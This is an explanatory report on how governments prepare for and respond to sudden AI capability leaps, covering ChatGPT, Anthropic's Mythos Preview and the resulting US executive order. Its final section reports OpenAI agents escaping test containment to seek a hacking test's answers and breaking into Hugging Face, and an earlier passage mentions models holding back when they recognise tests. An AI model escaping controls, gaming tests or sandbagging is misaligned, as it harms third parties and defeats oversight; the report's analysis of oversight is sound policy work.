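# Government contingency planning for sudden leaps in AI capability

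## What would a sudden leap in AI capability require of a government?

Government contingency planning for AI means deciding in advance what a state will do if AI systems become far more capable, far faster, than its officials expected. A plan sets out who does what, and with what authority. Governments have written such plans for pandemics, bank failures and cyberattacks. AI is a newer subject and an awkward one, because private companies build the most capable systems, and almost no one outside one company may know for some weeks what a new system can do.

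*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper on this problem and focused on the US federal government. It defines "emergency preparedness" as efforts to predict, detect or prevent AI emergencies in which time is short. Its approach comes from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats whose form and timing they do not know.

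### Frontier models and capability leaps

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence. Developers make one by training a very large neural network on text and other data, then training it further to behave as a useful assistant. They do not program its abilities individually, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it. The same model may write software, plan experiments and answer questions about viruses, so an improvement made for commercial reasons can also bring an ability that worries a defence ministry.

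A capability leap is an advance in what AI systems can do that is larger or faster than a government had planned for. The same model could be a leap for a government that had not expected it for another five years, but not for one whose officials had tested an early version and written a plan. Even steady progress can produce a leap if the government's plans assumed slower progress.

Claude Mythos Preview, from the US developer Anthropic, is the clearest recent case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model's announcement on 7 April, described a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities over earlier models. Mythos Preview could autonomously find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to a few partners for defensive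 work. That decision set off the government responses of spring 2026.

### A leap is different from an incident

Officials already have terms for AI going wrong. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents, which are AI systems that act by themselves in pursuit of a goal. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses a wider category that also includes attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction.

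All of these are events. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, fits the definition well because there was a victim and there were intruders to shut out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

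A capability leap may happen without an incident. A model could follow every instruction and stay inside every boundary, yet be able to do something no ministry has prepared for. Nobody complains, because nobody has been harmed. A weak model on a badly configured network can also cause an incident from which officials learn nothing new about the frontier. Some incidents do reveal a leap, but a government that relies on incident reports for warning will learn of some leaps only after the damage and miss others entirely.

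The agencies' guidance covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In the recovery stage, the operator verifies and strengthens containment before letting the agents resume work. A leap, by contrast, has no obvious recovery stage. Officials may persuade a developer to lock a model away, but other developers will probably build its equal, so officials must use the time before that happens.

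### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company before, or without, public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)* argued that the most advanced future systems would first be used this way, and Mythos followed that pattern. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review to check that the model would not damage company systems. It announced the model publicly six weeks later. During those six weeks, the new capability was mainly confined to Anthropic, though the company had also provided the model to external testers, including government organisations.

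The wait may be much longer, because a developer may release an internal model later or keep it in-house for its whole working life, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act (2025)* points out. Developers have a commercial reason to keep a model in-house, since it can help build its successor. For this reason, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to definitions that cover only models exclusive to the developer. They would count any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can buy access to the same model. Their definition is better for judging how fast a company's research is speeding up. But contingency planning is concerned with surprise, and unreleased models matter most there because no customer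 or outside researcher can discover by chance what they do.

### How testers look for dangerous capabilities

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities means giving it tasks that a dangerous system could do and a harmless one could not. Some tests are automatic, such as large sets of hacking problems with answers that a computer can check. In others, known as red-teaming, experts spend days trying to get harmful help from the model. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not, to measure how much it adds to what they could already do. Testers may also use a version without safeguards, because safeguards can block the finished product from doing tasks that the model is capable of.

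Assessment is slow partly because a model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into that network. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it poorly or allowed too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

Two government bodies do much of this work. One is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation that, by its own account, tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers about new capabilities and risks, and looks for technical remedies. Its research topics include cyber misuse, the strength of developers' safeguards, and whether models can do AI research, copy themselves or manipulate people. The UK government's 2023 founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, justified creating the institute on the grounds that only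 governments can run tests that bear on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company cannot easily check whether its model has described a working weapon if the correct answer is secret. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, in a 2026 reorganisation, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

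Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISI is industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assesses foreign models. In May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release.

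CAISI officially became CAISSI after President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). Most writing on the subject still uses the older name. In recent US documents, "SI" means AI in general, whatever the system's capability.

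AISI and CAISI test, research and advise. Other parts of government would be responsible for ordering a developer to do something or paying for a national effort to repair software.

### The chain from notice to action

Between a leap and a useful response lie six pieces of work: notice, technical assessment, decision, legal authority, action and public communication.

*Notice* means that someone in government learns that a leap may have happened. Wasil and colleagues imagined a company whose new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Some employees are alarmed, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Even a government with excellent scientists and good laws could not use them in that scenario if no one told it about the model.

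*Technical assessment* means judging whether a claimed ability is real, how much harm it could do, and how soon other developers will have it. Without their own assessment, ministers must either take the developer's word or ignore it. Either choice can be a mistake, and after a false alarm people will take the next warning less seriously.

A *decision* needs a person or committee empowered to choose among options, including doing nothing. If no one has that role, reports circulate between departments and each waits for another to act. *Legal authority* determines whether the government can require something or only request it. A request may be enough when the developer is willing, as Anthropic was when it voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview, but it has little effect on a company that fears losing its lead.

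*Action* requires people and equipment. An order to repair hospital software achieves nothing if the hospitals have no engineers to spare. *Public communication* matters for practical as well as democratic reasons, because the people who run hospitals, banks and power stations have to know what to do. If officials stay silent, those people will hear a garbled version from leaks, but saying too much too early may point attackers towards unrepaired flaws.

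Because each piece depends on the others, average readiness is a poor guide to the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six has a 90% chance of working, independently of the rest. The chance that all six work is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Now suppose a government spends heavily to perfect five of them, but the sixth has only a 50% chance of working. The chance that all six work is then 50%, slightly lower than in the first case.

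### How long the chain takes

The numbers in the table below are invented. The first column shows a government that hears about the leap quickly and already employs the experts it needs. In the second, the government takes 15 days to hear about the leap. In the third, it must spend 30 days hiring experts before the assessment can start. Public communication adds no days here because it runs alongside the other work.

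| Stage (days, all invented) | Prompt notice, experts in place | Late notice | Experts hired first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Hiring | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Technical assessment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Establishing legal authority | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Action | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **37** | **55** |

A government with both problems needs 67 days. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement. A 25-day response would have finished 17 days before the announcement and a 37-day response five days before it, but a government that had to recruit would still have been working. This comparison is generous to governments because it assumes the response starts on the first day of internal use. Another developer could also release a model sooner.

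The table also shows that keeping a standing team of testers saves 30 days, while halving the time ministers take to decide saves two. Some stages can also overlap. If government lawyers work out the legal position while the scientists are still testing, the time falls from 25 days to 22 without making the work any less careful.

### Preparing for one scenario or for many

Planners usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this "predict-then-act" and give the UK's experience as a warning. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

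The alternative is for planners to consider many different scenarios, work out what the government would have to be able to do in each, and invest first in the government capabilities that keep recurring. A plan for one scenario might include stockpiling a treatment for a particular engineered virus. But a secure room where cleared scientists can test an unreleased model would be useful whether the worry was viruses, hacking or runaway AI research, and so would an up-to-date list of whom to call at each developer.

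Planners still have to guess, because someone must choose the scenarios, and, as Mengesha and colleagues concede, the mix of scenarios then takes the place of explicit probabilities. General abilities are also not always enough, since good coordination alone cannot produce a vaccine. The case for putting them first is that forecasts about AI are often wrong, and general abilities lose less value when that happens.

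### Will leaps be sudden enough to need special plans?

A slow response matters more when the technology is improving quickly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reported in August 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human, was doubling roughly every seven months. If an ability doubles every *d* days and a response takes *T* days, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over that time. At seven months per doubling, it would grow by about 8% during a 25-day response and about 20% during a 55-day response, so officials would be acting on slightly outdated information. If the doubling time fell to an illustrative 30 days, the ability would reach about 1.8 and 3.6 times its starting level over the same periods, and officials would have to deal with a much more capable model than the one they had assessed.

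Those who expect such a change point to the automation of AI research. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predicting full automation by 2028. It also cites a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in which AI does over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Models would then build better models, and jumps as large as Mythos might come every week instead of rarely. In Anthropic's own benchmarking, its Mythos models are on a new and higher trendline.

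There is also substantial evidence against a sudden leap. According to IFP, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to causes other than AI-accelerated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Fully automating AI research might only maintain the current trend. Data could run short, and progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. On this view, governments need competent testers and ordinary legislation more than emergency machinery, which costs money and could be misused by a later government.

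IFP favours measures that have low costs or clear benefits even if the acceleration never comes, such as a better-funded CAISI and a settled division of labour between agencies. It warns that a government caught without a plan may resort to crude measures, and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Much of the response chain meets IFP's criteria, because testers, contacts and clear roles are useful however fast AI advances. The disagreement about suddenness matters mainly for the other measures, namely emergency powers, orders drafted in advance, and triggers, which are conditions agreed beforehand that start a response without a fresh debate. These are worth having only if events can move faster than the normal process of government. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks, which is faster than most legislatures act.

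## How quickly did governments react to ChatGPT?

The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was an early test of how governments react to a surprise in AI. Few had a policy on anything like it. In a foreword to the UK government's founding document for its AI Safety Institute, a minister called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and wrote of "rapid and unexpected progress". Less of the progress was new than that suggests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, described it as a sibling of the earlier model InstructGPT, and built it from a model that had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). The larger surprise was ChatGPT's popularity, which OpenAI later told a court in Rome it had not expected either.

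Governments' reactions to ChatGPT alone are hard to isolate because OpenAI released GPT-4, a clearly stronger model, on 14 March 2023. Governments that acted after that were reacting to a real advance in capability as well as to a popular product.

### The timeline

The table counts days from ChatGPT's release.

| Day | Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 | March 2023 | UK announces a taskforce on foundation models | New institution (announced) |
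| 120 | 30 March 2023 | Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | Existing power |
| 132 | 11 April 2023 | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | New law (draft) |
| 145 | 24 April 2023 | UK commits £100 million to the taskforce | Spending |
| 171 | 20 May 2023 | G7 leaders start the Hiroshima process on AI | Statement |
| 225 | 13 July 2023 | China publishes its final rules | New law |
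| 233 | 21 July 2023 | White House announces voluntary commitments from seven companies | Statement |
| 258 | 15 August 2023 | China's rules take effect | New law |
| 334 | 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Existing power |
| 336–337 | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UK | Statement |
| 337 | 2 November 2023 | UK launches its AI Safety Institute | New institution |
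| 373 | 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | New law (agreed) |
| 610 | 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | New law |
| 976 | 2 August 2025 | AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models apply | New law |

Governments took four to five months after ChatGPT's release to take the first coercive action and commit the first large sum of money. Setting up a working institution took most of a year. Binding law took from eight and a half months in China to more than two and a half years in the EU.

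### Why some steps came sooner

Statements are easy to make, but governments did not make most of those in the table until they met. The G7 leaders were already due to meet in Hiroshima in May 2023, and the process they started there produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers on 30 October. According to the AI Safety Institute, 28 countries agreed at Bletchley that AI "poses significant risks". Ministers told the UK Parliament that these countries also promised to keep working towards a shared scientific understanding of those risks. The White House commitments, which covered matters such as testing before release, needed only the companies' consent. None of these documents placed a legal duty on developers.

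Ministers can announce money quickly, but hiring takes longer. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* earmarked the money for infrastructure and public-service procurement, and its aims included economic growth and "sovereign" national capabilities as well as safety. By 18 June 2023, when ministers named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, safety research had become a key focus, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and had delegated authority so that the taskforce could make decisions quickly. AI companies promised it early or priority access to their models. On 2 November the taskforce became the permanent AI Safety Institute, later renamed the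 AI Security Institute. In early 2024, after almost eight months of operation, the institute reported that it had begun testing advanced models before their release. This was quick for a new public body, but more than a year after ChatGPT.

China wrote binding rules fastest, and it had a head start. Five days before ChatGPT appeared, Chinese regulators signed a regulation on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated media. An earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms had already created a registry in which companies must file details of their systems. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows that the concerns behind both regulations had been working through the bureaucracy since 2017. The generative AI rules took effect 126 days after the draft was published, compared with 186 days for the algorithm rules and 347 for the deep synthesis rules. The Cyberspace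 Administration of China and other ministries issued all three under existing statutes, so no legislature had to vote on them.

The rules also became narrower and less strict after the April draft. That draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), covered research and development as well as public services, and required generated content to be "true and accurate". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) requires providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, so a model deployed only internally falls outside the rules.

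The EU also had a head start. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so after ChatGPT's release legislators could add duties for general-purpose models to an existing bill. Even so, 603 of the 976 days between ChatGPT's release and those duties taking effect came after negotiators had reached a deal. Those days covered finishing the text, formal votes, and a transition period for companies to prepare. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began a year later, in August 2026.

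Executive Order 14110 came 334 days after ChatGPT's release, although a president can sign an order without waiting for Congress. Its length and the number of agencies it gave work to may explain some of the delay. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department had a further 90 days to put that requirement into effect.

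### Italy's order

The fastest coercive act came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, in response to a software bug. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and partial card details might also have been visible. The Garante opened its investigation after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). It issued its order ten days after the bug and four months after ChatGPT's launch.

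Italy's data protection authority based its order on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a regulator restrict a company's use of personal data. The authority found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about individuals, and did not check users' ages (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to reply. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in response.

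The authority moved quickly partly because an internal rule lets its president act alone in urgent cases, with the full board confirming the decision afterwards. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the board confirmed this decision nine days later, on 8 April. By then OpenAI's managers had met the board by video and offered to cooperate.

On 11 April the board set nine conditions. OpenAI had to:

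- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to people before they signed up;
- give people in Italy tools to object to the use of their data, and to have false information about them corrected or deleted;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users their age at once, and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May;
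- run a public information campaign, agreed with the authority, by 15 May.

OpenAI had until 30 April to meet all the conditions except the verification plan and the campaign. It reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ChatGPT returned the same day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). OpenAI told the authority that it was still researching how to correct false statements, and offered an email address and a form.

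A long dispute followed. OpenAI ran newspaper notices without the Italian authority's agreement. The authority objected strongly and later judged the company's plans for television and the press too weak. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over the missing breach notification, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and the media campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so the judge held that the Italian authority should have handed the case over before deciding it. The judge ruled only on which authority was competent and left open whether OpenAI had broken the law, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026)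 describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. The case did not cover the emergency order of 2023, and the judge noted that the GDPR still allows a national authority to take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need.

Italy used the same approach again in early 2025. After the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gained millions of downloads within days, Italy restricted the chatbot's use of Italian users' data, according to Garante Privacy (2026).

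The power would be of little use against a dangerous capability. None of the nine conditions affected what the model could do. If officials had feared that ChatGPT could break into hospital networks, they would still have needed a privacy violation to act, and OpenAI could have ended the suspension by fixing its privacy notices. The order also applied only to people in Italy, and the same model kept running everywhere else. If OpenAI had used the model only inside the company, there would have been no service to suspend.

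### How much ChatGPT says about an emergency

Governments may have been able to move much faster than these dates suggest. ChatGPT caused no emergency, so no one was asking the European Parliament to pass a law within days, and the EU could allow a transition period that would make no sense during a wave of attacks. The 976 days therefore don't show how long the EU would need to restrain a dangerous model.

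In other ways ChatGPT was an easy case. The product was public and free, so any official could try it, and the developer was willing to talk. Governments could therefore learn about the model and roughly assess its abilities with little effort, which they could not do with a model deployed only inside the company that built it. None of the steps in the table came within 42 days of ChatGPT's release, which is how long Mythos Preview was used internally.

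The better lesson is probably that officials who already had a legal power, a registry or a bill in progress acted sooner, or got further once they started, than those who had to create one. But those tools shaped which problem they addressed. Italy's privacy regulator found privacy violations, and China's internet regulator wrote rules about content. Neither addressed what malicious users could do with the model, which would matter most in a capability leap.

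### What became of the measures

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. He didn't need Congress to do this because the order was not legislation. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported that the White House had announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST soon after Biden signed the order. The Trump administration kept this testing body as CAISI, with a changed mission.

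The UK's institute also outlived the government that founded it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the UK responded to ChatGPT with an institute and a summit but, unlike the EU, left the development of frontier models unregulated. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so by July 2025.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, resemble those in Biden's rescinded order. Trump's order came 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about a sixth of the time between ChatGPT's release and Biden's order. It makes pre-release review of new models voluntary.

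## How did governments react to the AI surprises of 2026?

Unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to cause a stir, and it briefed US officials before announcing the model on 7 April 2026. The US response began within hours but then slowed, and Trump did not sign an executive order until June. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company. The victim had called the FBI, the first government body known to have heard of the attack.

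### What officials knew before 7 April

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks. According to ITPro, the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Banks, hospitals and governments depend on old code of this kind. Anthropic restricted the model's release to partners, through Project Glasswing, in the hope of getting such flaws fixed before attackers had a similar tool.

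An Anthropic official told reporters that the company had briefed senior people across the US government on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before any external release, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Those briefed included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. The official gave no dates, so the government may have known for most of the six weeks of internal use or for only a few days.

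Anthropic was in a legal fight with the US government at the time. After it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its products. A judge had blocked the designation while the case continued, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic still warned officials, but a more resentful company might not have.

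About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms were on the call, according to a CNBC report cited in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* adds that Vance, who had until then championed deregulation, became worried after a White House briefing on Mythos. He told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

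### The first week

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). OODA Loop reports that the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, and that only JPMorgan's could not.

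Assembling five such people on the day itself was partly luck, though it looks like the product of a rehearsed plan. The bankers were already in Washington for an industry group's meeting. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said so when he confirmed the Treasury meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The briefing was private, and the public heard of it two days later from unnamed sources. Community banks were not represented, even those that ran the same software as Citigroup.

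The UK's response was the best documented outside the US, and it consisted mainly of producing evidence about Mythos Preview's capabilities. AISI had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and had been tracking AI cyber capabilities since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier systems. Its results were public by 14 April, when the programmer Simon Willison discussed them in his blog post *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026).

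*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used simulated networks in which a model must link many steps into one attack. One test was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

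AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and pointed them to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for help.

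Mythos Preview had failed to complete a second simulation, an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned against taking comfort from this failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In results AISI published on 13 May, a newer version completed that simulation in three of ten attempts and the corporate attack in six of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Part of AISI's April assessment was out of date after about a month, before the US government had signed anything.

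### From announcement to executive order

The days in this table count from Anthropic's announcement.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| about −7 | about 31 March | Vance and Bessent question company heads |
| 0 | 7 April | Bessent and Powell brief bank chiefs |
| 7 or earlier | by 14 April | AISI publishes its evaluation |
| 21 or earlier | by 28 April | OpenAI and Anthropic brief staff of a House committee |
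| 27 | 4 May | Press reports that the White House is considering an order |
| 36 | 13 May | AISI publishes results for a newer version of Mythos |
| 44 | 21 May | Trump postpones the signing |
| 56 | 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 86 | 2 July | Deadline for the order's 30-day tasks |
| 116 | 1 August | Deadline for its 60-day tasks |
| 119 | 4 August | White House discusses the testing framework with companies |

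Congress was late to take up the cyber threats posed by the new models. The briefing for House Homeland Security Committee staff was one of the first lawmakers had received on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

In early May, White House officials were discussing a separate framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI for use in federal, state and local government. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites one source as saying that this work had begun before Mythos appeared. Officials may therefore have moved quickly in April and May partly because they already had a draft.

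The White House shared a draft of the executive order with companies late on Tuesday 19 May and planned a signing ceremony for that Thursday. Under the draft, developers would be asked to submit certain frontier models to the government at least 90 days before release and to give operators of critical infrastructure early access, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Participation was voluntary. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). CyberScoop reports that he was also worried about competition with China.

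Politico reported, according to SiliconANGLE, that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, had opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then worked with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a revised version 12 days after the postponement that cut the period of government access to a maximum of 30 days.

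The dates for Mythos Preview show how much that cut matters. Thirty days of access before the 7 April announcement would have begun on 8 March, when Anthropic had been using the model for 12 days. Ninety days would have begun on 7 January, seven weeks before internal use started, so Anthropic would have had to hand over an unfinished model or postpone the announcement to late May. The longer period would have given testers far more time, but developers that release new models every few months had reason to dislike it.

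### What the order asked for

Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concentrates on cybersecurity. Agencies had 30 days, until 2 July, for these tasks:

- The Defense Department and the committee responsible for national security systems had to give priority to defending their networks.
- CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools.
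- The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.
- The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money that could support AI tools for finding flaws.

The government also had until 1 August to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and design the voluntary framework for pre-release access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, designates a model a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold on the classified test. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new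 models. Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, three days after the order. It covers the use of AI in national security and includes a reserve of outside experts.

The division of labour was new. The Treasury had played almost no part in AI policy six months earlier, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the past year, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The order gave no leading role to CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the developers. It mentions only CAISI's parent agency, NIST, as a body to consult.

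### Did agencies meet the deadlines?

There is little evidence on whether agencies met the 2 July deadline. A week later, the Congressional Research Service published a list of every task, its lead agency and its due date, but did not record which tasks were finished. It did find reason for doubt about the clearinghouse, because the order relied on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for 2027.

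The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and other companies on 4 August, but did not plan to publish it. Reporters disagreed about whether it was complete. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the companies had reviewed the "current draft" and that its status was unclear. Gioino (2026), writing for the same magazine on the same day, called it finished. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, also treats it as final and reports that it excludes open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and encourages companies to share other covered models as close to public release as possible.

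On paper, the government met the deadline or missed it by a few days. Five weeks later, people familiar with the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that basic questions were still open, including how a developer should engage the government. A White House official said work with industry on implementation was continuing. One commentator at Semafor thought the framework's immaturity mattered more than the secrecy, since there was not yet much of a method to hide.

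Officials had begun reviewing models before the framework was in place. They worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government access to a cybersecurity model before releasing it later that month, according to Forlini. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two newer models for 18 days.

### The containment failures

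The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a hacking test. The table shows who found out about the breach and when, based mainly on Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Reuters' sources place the first escape attempt around 9 July.

| Date (July 2026) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Hugging Face detects and stops an intruder it cannot identify |
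| 16 | Hugging Face tells the public that an autonomous AI agent attacked it |
| 18–19 | OpenAI staff find signs of the escape in the company's own logs |
| before about 20 | The FBI hears of the attack from Hugging Face |
| about 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face first speak about it |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
| by 23 | A White House official confirms that Trump's technology adviser has been briefed |

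OpenAI disputes parts of this account. A spokeswoman told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies" but named none. OpenAI (2026) credits its own security team with discovering the activity internally. This is consistent with the sequence above, since the team could have made the discovery after Hugging Face went public.

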